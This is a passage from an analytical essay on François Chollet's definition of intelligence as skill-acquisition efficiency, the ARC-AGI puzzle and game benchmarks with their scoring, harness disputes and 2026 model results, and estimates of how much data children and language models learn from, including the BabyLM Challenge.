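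He gives examples of where that range ends. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, have more trouble in three, and effectively cannot do it in four. He therefore reserves "generality" for the ability to handle entirely new tasks within the range of human experience. He thinks human tasks are the only range that researchers can currently assess meaningfully, though he accepts that other kinds of intelligence could exist.

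A fair comparison with people also has to allow for what people know at birth. Chollet sets aside reflexes, which matter only to someone building an artificial body. Inborn ways of learning, such as an expectation that causes precede effects, should not count as a head start either, because they are part of the intelligence he wants to measure. That leaves inborn knowledge about the world. For this he relies on the theory of core knowledge, associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, which describes four systems:

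- **Objects.** Things hold together as they move, continue to exist, and affect one another only by contact.
- **Agents.** Some things have goals and act efficiently to achieve them.
- **Number.** Small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
- **Space.** Places and shapes have distances, directions, and an inside and an outside.

Chollet expects the full list of innate human knowledge to be short. Natural selection adds information to genes very slowly, and only about features of the environment that stay the same for a very long time, so people cannot have inherited much knowledge that other primates lack.

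He also acknowledges that psychologists have not settled the list. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, notes that Spelke and her colleague Katherine Kinzler thought there might be a fifth system, for representing social partners. ARC Prize counts as priors both knowledge present at birth and knowledge that children acquire very early with little explicit teaching. This definition is easier to apply because nobody has to determine exactly what a newborn knows. But it also includes some of what infants learn by watching the world, so the comparison leaves out the experience they needed to learn it.

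### From a scale to a pass mark

The 2019 formula gives a score but sets no threshold for AGI. Chollet wrote that general intelligence was a spectrum. ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded, has since turned the measure into a definition of AGI, and the wording has become stricter. At its launch, ARC Prize defined AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) attributes a similar definition to Chollet and adds that the system must solve problems it wasn't designed or trained for. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

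This supplies the threshold for efficiency that premise 1 needs. The word "any" also means that learning some tasks very efficiently can't make up for being unable to learn others. Suppose a system learns half of all human tasks ten times as efficiently as people do and cannot learn the other half. If a person scores 1 on every task, the system averages 5, so it scores higher than the person on the 2019 formula. But it isn't an AGI under the newer definition, because it can't acquire some skills.

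Taken literally, the newer definition may exclude every individual person too. Some people can become concert violinists and others research mathematicians, but probably no one could learn every skill that some human has learned. If the standard is a typical person instead, someone has to decide which skills a typical person could acquire, because ARC Prize's one-sentence definition doesn't specify them.

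It also leaves open what "efficiently" means. Chollet's formula counts information, though he suggests that others could add terms for computation, time, energy or risk. *ARC-AGI-3* combines all of these into one measure, the number of actions a player takes in an unfamiliar game, and ignores anything the player does internally between actions. A system could therefore use an enormous amount of computation and still count as efficient, like the tomato program that spent ten days studying 50 photographs.

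The requirement of breadth explains why ARC Prize did not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, even though the model used fewer actions than people on ARC Prize's games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Astra's result is evidence of efficient learning in that setting, but by this definition an AGI must learn efficiently across every skill people can acquire.

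### Nobody can calculate the score

Nobody can calculate Chollet's score exactly, for the same reason as with Legg and Hutter's. Gurevich adds that no program can even estimate $H(s)$ to within a fixed margin of error for every string. A compression program can show that a string's shortest description is no longer than a certain length, but in general nobody can tell how much shorter it might be. In practice, someone using Chollet's formula would also have to find the shortest adequate program for every task in the scope, and nobody has written an adequate program of any length for tasks such as practising law or looking after a child.

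The choice of programming language also affects the result, as it does for Legg and Hutter's measure. Theorists usually ignore this because switching languages never changes the length of the shortest program by more than a fixed number of bits, but Gurevich shows that it can greatly change a ratio. If the top of the difficulty fraction is 1 bit and the bottom is 100, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that adds a million bits to every program, the fraction becomes 1,000,001 over 1,000,100, so the same task has a difficulty of almost 1.

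Gurevich's change would raise the scores of Systems C and D from 2.5 and 1.25 to about 3,336 and 1,668. C would still score twice as high as D, because priors and experience are differences between two lengths, so the extra million bits cancel out. However, easy and hard generalizations would have almost the same difficulty, so the average over many tasks could change a great deal. Other changes of language could reverse the order of two systems even on a single task. For example, if the language had a short command for something that one system knew from the start, that knowledge would no longer count among the system's priors.

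Gurevich accepts that researchers could agree on one language with as little built-in information as possible. Bennett makes a more basic objection, arguing that software has no level of intelligence on its own because success depends on the software, the machine that runs it and the environment together. For example, the same control program might quickly learn to walk in one robot and never learn in another with weaker legs. Chollet's formula can still compare complete systems in a stated environment, but it can't separate the software's contribution from the machine's.

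These objections would be decisive if anyone used the formula to produce scores. Gurevich himself sees the mathematics as a source of ideas. He does not think it is important to Chollet's approach, and notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it. Chollet presents the formula as a target that researchers could approximate and suggests using people's performance on a task to estimate how hard the generalization is.

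ARC Prize uses a rough version of the mathematics to check whether two of its games are really different. Its developers look for one program that solves both games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If they find one, the games probably have too much in common, but failing to find one doesn't prove that no such program exists.

### The value of different tasks

Even with perfect measurements, the score would depend on which tasks count and how much. Suppose System F scores 2 on spatial tasks and 1 on language tasks, while System G scores 1 on spatial tasks and 2.5 on language tasks. If both kinds of task have a value of 1, G is more intelligent, with an average of 1.75 against 1.5. If the value of spatial tasks rises to 3, F is more intelligent, with an average of 3.5 against 2.75.

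Chollet acknowledges that these values are subjective and chooses to value the tasks that matter to people. That rules out absurd choices, but people still disagree about whether learning to comfort a friend matters more than learning algebra. The ARC Prize definition avoids this problem when deciding whether a system passes, because it requires human efficiency at every skill. Measuring how close a system is to passing would still require weighting the skills.

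Aguilera Briones raises a related criticism, that a definition tied to one kind of abstract puzzle may measure only skill at those puzzles. Defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and that people find them easy, so a failure points to a real weakness. This reply supports using the tests to detect failure more than using them to prove general ability, since a system could do well on them and still learn poorly elsewhere. The criticism also applies more to the tests than to the 2019 definition, which allows any range of tasks.

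### A fast learner that knows nothing

By Chollet's definition, a fast learner such as System B would be highly intelligent even if it knew nothing yet. This seems wrong for everyday purposes. Someone who needs a diagnosis wants a doctor who already knows medicine and has little use for a machine that could become an excellent doctor by next month.

Chollet would accept this description of his view. He thinks skill is the right measure when the only goal is to perform a fixed task, so his definition gives no reason to choose the machine over the doctor. The definition is for systems that must handle situations their developers did not foresee. The objection therefore shows that intelligence as he defines it differs from usefulness, and he does not deny this.

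A harder problem is separating learning ability from knowledge. A doctor can learn a new treatment faster than a lawyer because she understands the body. She gets no credit for this advantage under the formula, since her medical knowledge counts as a prior. But suppose she also learned in medical school how to test a hypothesis, and this helps her with every new subject. It is unclear whether that skill is knowledge, which the measure should subtract, or part of her ability to learn, which it should count. Chollet concedes that the line between the two is subjective, even for inborn abilities such as navigation.

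In a reply that Gurevich quotes, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant grants that Chollet has a model but asks what real-world phenomenon it describes, since "intelligence" in ordinary use covers too much for any model to match. Gurevich also doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning, though he finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

Chollet had already said that he was not offering the "one true" definition and did not expect everyone to agree on it. He wanted a definition that would give researchers a useful goal and help them design better tests. This is a reasonable defence of the definition as a guide to research, but it gives no reason to prefer premise 1 to rival definitions of AGI.

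### Whether training counts as priors or experience

A language model has usually processed trillions of tokens before anyone asks it to learn something new. Chollet's definition doesn't specify whether this counts as prior knowledge or experience. Priors are whatever the system contains at the start of the training phase, so the answer depends on when that phase begins. For simplicity, he assumes in his formal setup that a system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge, though he says the setup could be extended to systems that learn throughout their lifetimes.

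Although the formula adds priors and experience together, it matters whether pretraining counts as experience or the finished model counts as the starting point. Priors include only the information the system has retained, while experience includes all the useful information it received, even what it failed to absorb and had to see again. Treating the finished model as the starting point therefore leaves out any waste in pretraining.

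Suppose a person and a language model both learn an unfamiliar board game to the same standard. In this invented example the difficulty stays at 0.45, although in practice it could also change with the starting point.

| The count begins | Person: priors + experience | Person's ratio | Model: priors + experience | Model's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the first lesson in the game | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.75 |
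| At birth, or with random parameters | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 | 0.45 | 0 + 6.0 = 6.0 | 0.075 |

The person and the model are equally intelligent on this task if we count from the first lesson. If we count from the beginning, the person is six times as efficient, because the model received far more relevant information in pretraining than it retained. The person appears ten times as efficient if we count the person from the first lesson but the model from its random parameters, as people often do with the driving example.

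Chollet's own examples favour counting pretraining as part of a language model's learning. He describes a neural network's training procedure as the intelligent system and the finished network as a skill program. By analogy, the pretraining process would be the learner, and a language model with fixed parameters would be its product. But a model that learns a new notation from its prompt also behaves like a learner, and Chollet's terms can describe it as one if its changing working memory counts as part of the system.

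His advice on fair comparisons allows a third conclusion, that we cannot say whether language models learn less efficiently than people. Since nobody can measure priors exactly, he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, and says that a test based on human core knowledge should not be used for a system that starts with much more knowledge. If pretraining counts as prior knowledge, this rule could exclude language models from the comparison.

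ARC Prize addresses this by using tasks where the extra knowledge should not help. A model's knowledge of French law adds almost nothing to its priors for an abstract puzzle, because the formula includes only relevant information. If a puzzle requires only core knowledge, the person and the model start roughly level, and the test can compare what each learns from there. The test measures how well the finished model learns, but it does not measure how efficiently pretraining produced that model.

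The organisation also argues that knowledge explains much of what current models can do. *ARC-AGI-3* claims that models reason well only in fields that their training covered thoroughly and where a computer could check their answers, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of a field. If that is right, the models have high priors in the fields where they perform well, so their performance there adds little to their intelligence as the formula measures it. But the claim overstates the contrast with people, because someone who has never studied chemistry also reasons badly about it. The useful comparison is how much a model and a person would each have to learn before they could reason well in a field.

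## Measuring efficient learning with the ARC-AGI tests

Since nobody can calculate Chollet's score, he published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, alongside his 2019 paper as a rough measure of the same thing. The puzzles require only core knowledge, and every test-taker sees the same few examples, so priors and experience should be about the same for everyone. If they are, whoever solves more puzzles learns more efficiently.

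### Puzzles with an unstated rule

In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver sees several pairs of coloured grids. The first grid in each pair has green lines on a black background. The second is the same, except that yellow fills every area the green lines completely enclose. The solver then gets a new grid of green lines and has to produce its partner, with every cell the right colour. The solver isn't told the rule, and a simpler guess such as "black cells next to green turn yellow" fails wherever a loop has a gap in it.

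People take about 30 seconds on an average puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. AI systems took years to make substantial progress. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best competition score reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters on each puzzle's examples before answering. OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, made the next large advance.

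ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It kept the grids but used rules with several interacting steps, and people needed about 300 seconds per puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) reported that, at launch, language models without a reasoning stage scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single digits. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that sixteen months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on the first test.

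ARC Prize suspects that practice explains part of this. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, then repeat this millions of times. While testing Google's Gemini 3, ARC Prize noticed that the model matched the digits in the grids to the correct ARC colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only digits and never mentioned ARC. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. After that much practice, a high score may reflect priors more than learning, so ARC Prize designed the third test to be harder to practise for.

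### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In the original prompt, AI systems were told little more than that they were playing a game and that their goal was to win. Human testers got the same information.

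Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows the player the basics, while later levels combine what the player has learned with new rules. In one maze-like game, the player has to find a route while dealing with guards and moving patrols. To make sure that players couldn't win by luck, ARC Prize had a program press random keys for a million steps and required that it beat no level after the first.

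The public can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

An action is any move that affects the game. Reasoning and calculations between moves are not counted. The count includes moves made to find out how the game works as well as moves that carry out a plan, so pressing a key just to see what happens counts as one action for a person or a machine.

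### How the scoring works

The score for each completed level $l$ is

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

where $h_l$ is the human baseline, in actions, and $a_l$ is the number of actions the AI system took. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1% instead of the 10% that a plain ratio would give. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132%, but ARC Prize's descriptions put the maximum at 115%.)

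A model never earns that 1% in an official run, because ARC Prize stops it at five times the human baseline to save money. Finishing exactly at the limit earns 4%, and a model that needs more actions gets nothing for the level. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks half marks would be too generous for a player who needed twice as many actions as a person.

Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6, so the last level is worth 6/21 of the score and a player who never finishes it can score at most 15/21, or 71%. A player can score at most 100% on any game, and the final score is the average over all games.

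For the baseline, ARC Prize recruited members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. Usually ten or more people tried each game, once each. ARC Prize counts only first attempts because a second attempt would partly measure memory of the first.

The baseline for each level was originally the second-best player's number of actions. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 people, ARC Prize explains that it changed the baseline to the median among players who completed the level. On at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player had any way of knowing, so under the original rule one lucky person could set a baseline that nobody could match by reasoning alone. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a player who was well ahead on every other level could make up for one poor result.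 Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people completed each one, not that a typical person would. People finished the game in 145 of the 342 published attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of fourteen finished one of the hardest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester would have scored 48%. The baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level, so matching it throughout the test is harder than matching the average tester.

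### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any frontier model, 0.50% when recalculated with the median baseline. Two newer models did no better that spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly, according to later figures in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
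| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

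ARC Prize changed the test conditions when it tested Opus 4.8, rewriting the prompt to invite models to leave notes for themselves. According to its posts in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, it did not retest six earlier models because of the cost. The October and November entries give one figure per model without naming the harness, so those figures may not be comparable with Opus 5's 30.16%.

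A player can score 100% on a game while falling below the human baseline on a level, although ARC Prize describes 100% as matching or beating the baseline on every level. In a six-level game, a player who earned 25% on the first level and 115% on each of the other five would still score 100%.

### What a harness is

A language model needs a program called a harness to play a game. The harness sends the model each frame, reads its reply and passes the chosen action to the game. It also controls how much of the game's history the model receives.

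In July, ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of its moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the conversation could hold only about 42 frames. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 Sol played badly because it had to work the game out again before each move. It reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

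According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings makes the comparison between models fair. In September it kept this setup as the Standard harness but also began reporting results from a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features the model's developer designed.

For GPT-6 Astra, the choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. On the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including with reasoning effort set to "none". *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, notes that this minimum is 34 points above Astra's best score on the Standard harness. The article also criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and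 GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had published itself. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where the matching figure for Astra is 62.7%.

The Standard harness tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter tests how well the model plays when it keeps its reasoning from one move to the next. That seems the better comparison with people, since the human testers could remember their reasoning between moves. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, because it tests them all under the same conditions.

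Live Science reports a complaint that the adapter is proprietary and unavailable to rival developers. The memory features belong to OpenAI, but ARC Prize publishes its testing code along with descriptions of both harnesses.

Some harnesses do much more than preserve memory. Researchers at Duke University built one, with three of the public games in mind, that let a model run code on its record of past moves. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game the score stayed at 0.0%. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, more than three times the official score. ARC Prize has released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. This is an extreme case of what Chollet calls buying skill, because people have already done all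 the learning. The objection doesn't apply to the adapter, because keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about how to play.

### Fewer actions than people

Astra outperformed people on 96% of levels in a run with the adapter at maximum effort. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. At that rate, it would need about 29 actions on a level where the median successful player needed 60.

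ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people once they understand it. Its researchers had not expected this. Before the launch, they thought action efficiency would continue to distinguish people from machines, because even an AI system that could finish a game might need to explore far more first. Astra recorded the rules in a compressed notation of its own. For example, one plan for moving a game's sliding parts began "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

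This is strong evidence against one version of premise 2, the claim that AI systems learn less efficiently than people. Astra needed less experience than most of the people who succeeded, if experience is counted from the first move of an unfamiliar game. But this measure leaves out the cost of the run, Astra's thinking between moves and all its earlier training. Someone who counts a model's learning from its random initial parameters could accept every figure in the table and still believe premise 2.

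Fewer actions also don't always mean faster learning. Suppose two players each spend ten moves discovering a game's rules. One then plans a 15-move route to the goal, while the other wanders for 40 moves. The first player used half as many actions, 25 instead of 50, but both learned the rules equally fast. Some of Astra's advantage may come from this kind of planning, but the total number of actions can't show how much.

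### Practice on similar games

A developer could train a model on thousands of games that imitate those in the test, as developers probably did with the earlier puzzles. The model could then get an excellent score that shows little about how it learns something truly unfamiliar.

ARC Prize tries to prevent this by testing on hidden games that differ from the public ones. The difference seems to be real, because according to ARC Prize, one prize-winner in its 2026 competition found that checks on the public games did not reliably predict the hidden score. The organisation also intends to report official scores only for systems that nobody has prepared for the test, but this is hard to enforce because outsiders can't inspect a company's training data. The company's model also receives the frames of the 55 semi-private games during testing, which ARC Prize acknowledges carries a small risk of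 a leak.

Practice on the older puzzles doesn't seem to be enough to do well on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Several other models show the same pattern. The leading models must have something these lack, but we can't tell from the scores whether it is better general learning or practice on games.

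### Scoring that favours people

The forum commenter momom2 complains that ARC Prize "cook their metrics" to give people high scores and machines low ones. The headline comparison at launch was misleading. The human figure of 100% meant that each game had been solved by at least one person, while the AI figure of under 1% was based on the square of AI systems' efficiency relative to successful players. OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester is a fairer human figure, although it comes from the easier public games.

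But squaring explains only a small part of the gap. If ARC Prize had scored the same runs with the unsquared ratio, Opus 4.6's 0.50% could have risen to about 7% at most. The early models were failing to complete levels, so they would have scored poorly under any reasonable method. The complaint that the test can't measure superhuman play is stronger. Because scores are capped at 115% per level and 100% per game, the test can barely distinguish the best models now, and a system that needed half as many actions as people would get the same score as one that needed a tenth as many.

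### Seeing or learning

People see coloured shapes on the screen, but a language model receives a grid of symbols. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that success at ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception rather than planning. If so, a system that learns quickly may still score low because its perception is poor. The winning entry in a 2025 trial competition fits this view. It used a small image-processing network to predict which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. However, it succeeded largely by trying many promising actions, so it did not learn very efficiently.

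ARC Prize designed the games to test reasoning and made them turn-based so that quick reactions wouldn't matter. It cites the Duke harness as evidence that models can perceive the grids well enough, since Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game. But that harness let the model analyse the frames with code, which may have helped it perceive them. Astra's results are more convincing, because its scores at maximum effort were 36 points apart on two harnesses that, according to ARC Prize, differ in what the model remembers. Perception was therefore not Astra's main difficulty on the Standard harness, though it could still hold back the much smaller systems in the competition, which have to run offline on a single graphics processor.

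### Closed games and the open world

The games are also much simpler than most of what people learn. They are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a careful player can often learn a rule from one attempt. A new manager who changes the staff rota and sees sales rise can't easily tell whether the rota was the cause. The games are short as well. People who completed one took a median of 8.1 minutes, and the test doesn't measure whether a player still has the skill the next day.

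ARC Prize accepts that the format is narrow. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not prove that a system was AGI. GPT-6.2 Astra later became the first model to score 100%, and ARC Prize did not claim that this proved it was AGI. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that the model's users were still complaining of faults. ARC Prize is now considering how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

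## How much data people and language models learn from

The ARC-AGI-3 scores don't account for the trillions of tokens that developers used to train each model. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that models train on close to a million times as much data as a person receives growing up. His figure counts only words. If everything a child sees, hears and touches is included, the child receives more data than the model by some counts.

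### Counting words

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has had about 105,000 waking hours by the age of 18, so the total is

$$2{,}000\times 105{,}000\approx 210\text{ million words}$$

which he rounds to 200 million. He says that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 10 trillion tokens, the model gets 50,000 times as much text as the person, and at 100 trillion it gets 500,000 times as much. The ratio reaches a million only if the model trains on 200 trillion tokens, so Patel's headline figure needs the top of his range.

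The companies with the strongest closed models don't publish the size of their training sets, but some developers of open models do. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba 36 trillion for Qwen 3, and Meta 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Training sets of 15 to 40 trillion tokens give ratios of 75,000 to 200,000. These models came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have used more. Patel also counts each word as one token. If a word takes one and a third tokens on average, the ratios fall by a quarter.

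His figure for people is fairly generous, at least for small children. At 2,000 words an hour, a person would take in nearly 12 million words a year. Gilkerson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that children between two months and four years old hear a few million adult words a year. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the total at about 50 million words by the age of five. The essay *AI Learning Efficiency* starts from a deliberate overestimate of 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, or 105 million words by the age of four, and suggests the true number is 10 to 100 times smaller.

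Not all of those words are equally useful either. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children learning English get little from speech they overhear. Tsimane children, who grow up in a forager-farmer society, hear very little speech addressed to them but still learn to talk.

So people learn language from far fewer words than developers give to models, and no plausible recount would change that. But the ratio measures how much text developers used, which may be much more than a model needs to learn what a person knows. A leading model also learns dozens of languages and a good deal of law, medicine and programming, and it wouldn't need all that text just to learn to speak like a five-year-old.

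### Counting what the senses deliver

Children also learn what words mean by looking at things. LeCun estimated in 2024 how much data reaches a child's brain through the eyes by the age of four. He assumed two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, over 16,000 waking hours, or 57.6 million seconds:

$$(2\times10^{6})\times 10\times(5.76\times10^{7})\approx 1.15\times10^{15}\text{ bytes}$$

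The four-year-old's total is 1.15 petabytes. A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, takes up 20 terabytes, so by this count the child has received about 57 times as much data as the model.

A correction posted on LessWrong in 2026 replaced several of these assumptions. The most important was the signalling rate. In 2006, Koch and colleagues published measurements of nerve cells in guinea-pig retinas responding to natural scenes. From these they estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through roughly a million fibres. That is 10 *bits* per fibre, whereas LeCun had assumed 10 *bytes*, or 80 bits. The correction also allows for the overlap between the two eyes, which see mostly the same scene, by counting the second eye as only 20% extra. Over about 200 million waking seconds up to the age of twelve, the total is

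$$(1.2\times10^{7})\times(2\times10^{8})=2.4\times10^{15}\text{ bits}$$

or about 300 terabytes.

For the text, the correction uses a larger corpus of 40 trillion tokens and counts its information content instead of its storage size. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so at four characters per token, the corpus contains $1.6\times10^{14}$ bits. The twelve-year-old's eyes have delivered 15 times as much. If we count each token at its storage size of 16 bits, the ratio falls to about four. Hearing, touch and the sense of the body's position might double the child's total.

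Patel gets a very different number for the same experience. He estimates that all of a person's sensory input up to adulthood comes to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, much less than a model's training set. The two estimates differ because of compression. A model that accepts images usually converts each picture into perhaps a few hundred tokens, each summarising a patch of it, rather than treating every pixel as a token. If a person's eyes supplied one 260-token picture every waking second for 18 years, the total would be about 100 billion tokens, which is within Patel's range.

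The retinas send about 12 million bits in that same second, so each of the 260 tokens represents about 46,000 bits of nerve signal. At 16 bits per token with no further compression, the signals up to the age of twelve would amount to 150 trillion tokens. Whether the child or the model learns from more data therefore depends on how much of the signal we think the child can use.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) argues that the raw signalling rate is meaningless because almost all sensory input is predictable. Someone looking at a computer screen receives millions of bits a second but very little new information. Small models can easily learn to predict images and sound. In text-to-image programs, the part that processes the text is often far bigger than the part that generates the image.

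This is a strong objection to the figure of 15, because the calculation removes predictable information from the text but leaves most of it in the visual data. It treats neighbouring nerve fibres as if they carried unrelated signals, and it counts a wall again for every second the child looks at it. Patel's figure may err in the other direction. A hundred nearly identical views of a turning cup are redundant to someone who understands cups, but they may be how an infant learns that a cup keeps its shape. Many leading models also train on images and video, so a fair count would have to add those to the model's side.

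### Blind and deafblind people

People who receive far less sensory data are just as intelligent, which is the strongest objection to counting sensory data. Patel points out that blind people and deaf people may lack abilities tied to the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deafblind people make the objection stronger, because they lack both of the senses that carry the most data.

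By one rough and disputed estimate, vision accounts for more than 99% of the data that reaches the brain. If the share is exactly 99%, a blind child would receive about $2.4\times10^{13}$ bits from the other senses by the age of twelve, which is about a seventh of the information in the 40-trillion-token corpus. A sighted child would receive 15 times as much as the corpus contains. This large difference has no obvious effect on intelligence, which suggests that the sheer amount of data doesn't explain why people learn so well.

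One reply is that the senses can substitute for each other. A child can learn by touch or by sight that objects are solid, that they stay where people leave them, and that a room has a layout. A child can therefore do without one of these senses, but might not be able to do without both. Deafblind people can still touch, smell, move, and feel the results of what they do. Their intelligence shows that people don't need a petabyte of vision, but it doesn't show that people could learn from words alone, because nobody has grown up that way.

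Another reply is that the 99% figure may be too high. If the other senses together deliver as much information as vision, as the LessWrong correction suggests they might, a blind child loses only half the total and still receives more than the corpus contains. The objection is much weaker on that estimate. People are also born with brains shaped by evolution, which may let them learn the same lessons from much less evidence.

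Patel also argues that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is less convincing, since signing is language too, and a child whose family signs all day could take in plenty of it. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says that deaf or blind people do much worse on language tasks but often reason normally about unfamiliar problems. It doesn't separate people who learned to sign early from those who learned late. If the difference in language is real, though, missing input does impair ability, mainly in language.

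The objection refutes the simplest argument from LeCun's number, that people are intelligent because they have seen so much. But it doesn't make Patel's comparison of words with words fair, because even a deafblind person has learned from much more than words.

### Models trained on a child's share of words

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving a model about as many words as a child hears and testing what it learns. *AI Learning Efficiency* predicts that such a model will fail to learn language, arguing that the technique behind language models is fundamentally incompatible with learning it from only millions of tokens.

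The BabyLM Challenge has tested this since 2023. Entrants train a language model from scratch on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply a collection of text, including about 28 million words from transcripts of conversations with children. The rest is children's books, film subtitles, adult conversation and simplified Wikipedia articles. Entrants can use other text if they stay within the limit.

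At first, entrants could repeat the same text as often as they liked. The organisers found in 2024 that entries using more computation tended to score higher, and they considered hundreds of repetitions unrealistic for a child. Since 2025, they have limited total exposure to a billion words in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller one, which usually means ten passes through the text. Bazin and colleagues object that even ten passes is generous, because a child hears each sentence only once. The organisers defend repetition by arguing that people can remember what they have heard and learn from it again.

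The main test of grammar, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people agree with the answer key about 90% of the time. According to Bazin and colleagues, GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, did best, scoring 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some small models match a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on this test, although Meta trained its Llama models on trillions of tokens.

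The prediction in *AI Learning Efficiency* is wrong for this part of language. A model can learn most of what BLiMP tests from about as many words as a child encounters, and training on more text makes little difference.

GPT-BERT did well by combining two training exercises, predicting the next token and filling in missing tokens from the words on both sides. The other winning methods also mostly changed the training exercise. In 2025, the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track hid difficult tokens more often than easy ones. The winner in the 100-million-word track was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with varying amounts missing. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a separate contest with a limit of 102 million words, the winning model also learned to predict how Chinese words are pronounced. Many entrants have trained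 models on easy text before hard text, but this has not consistently helped.

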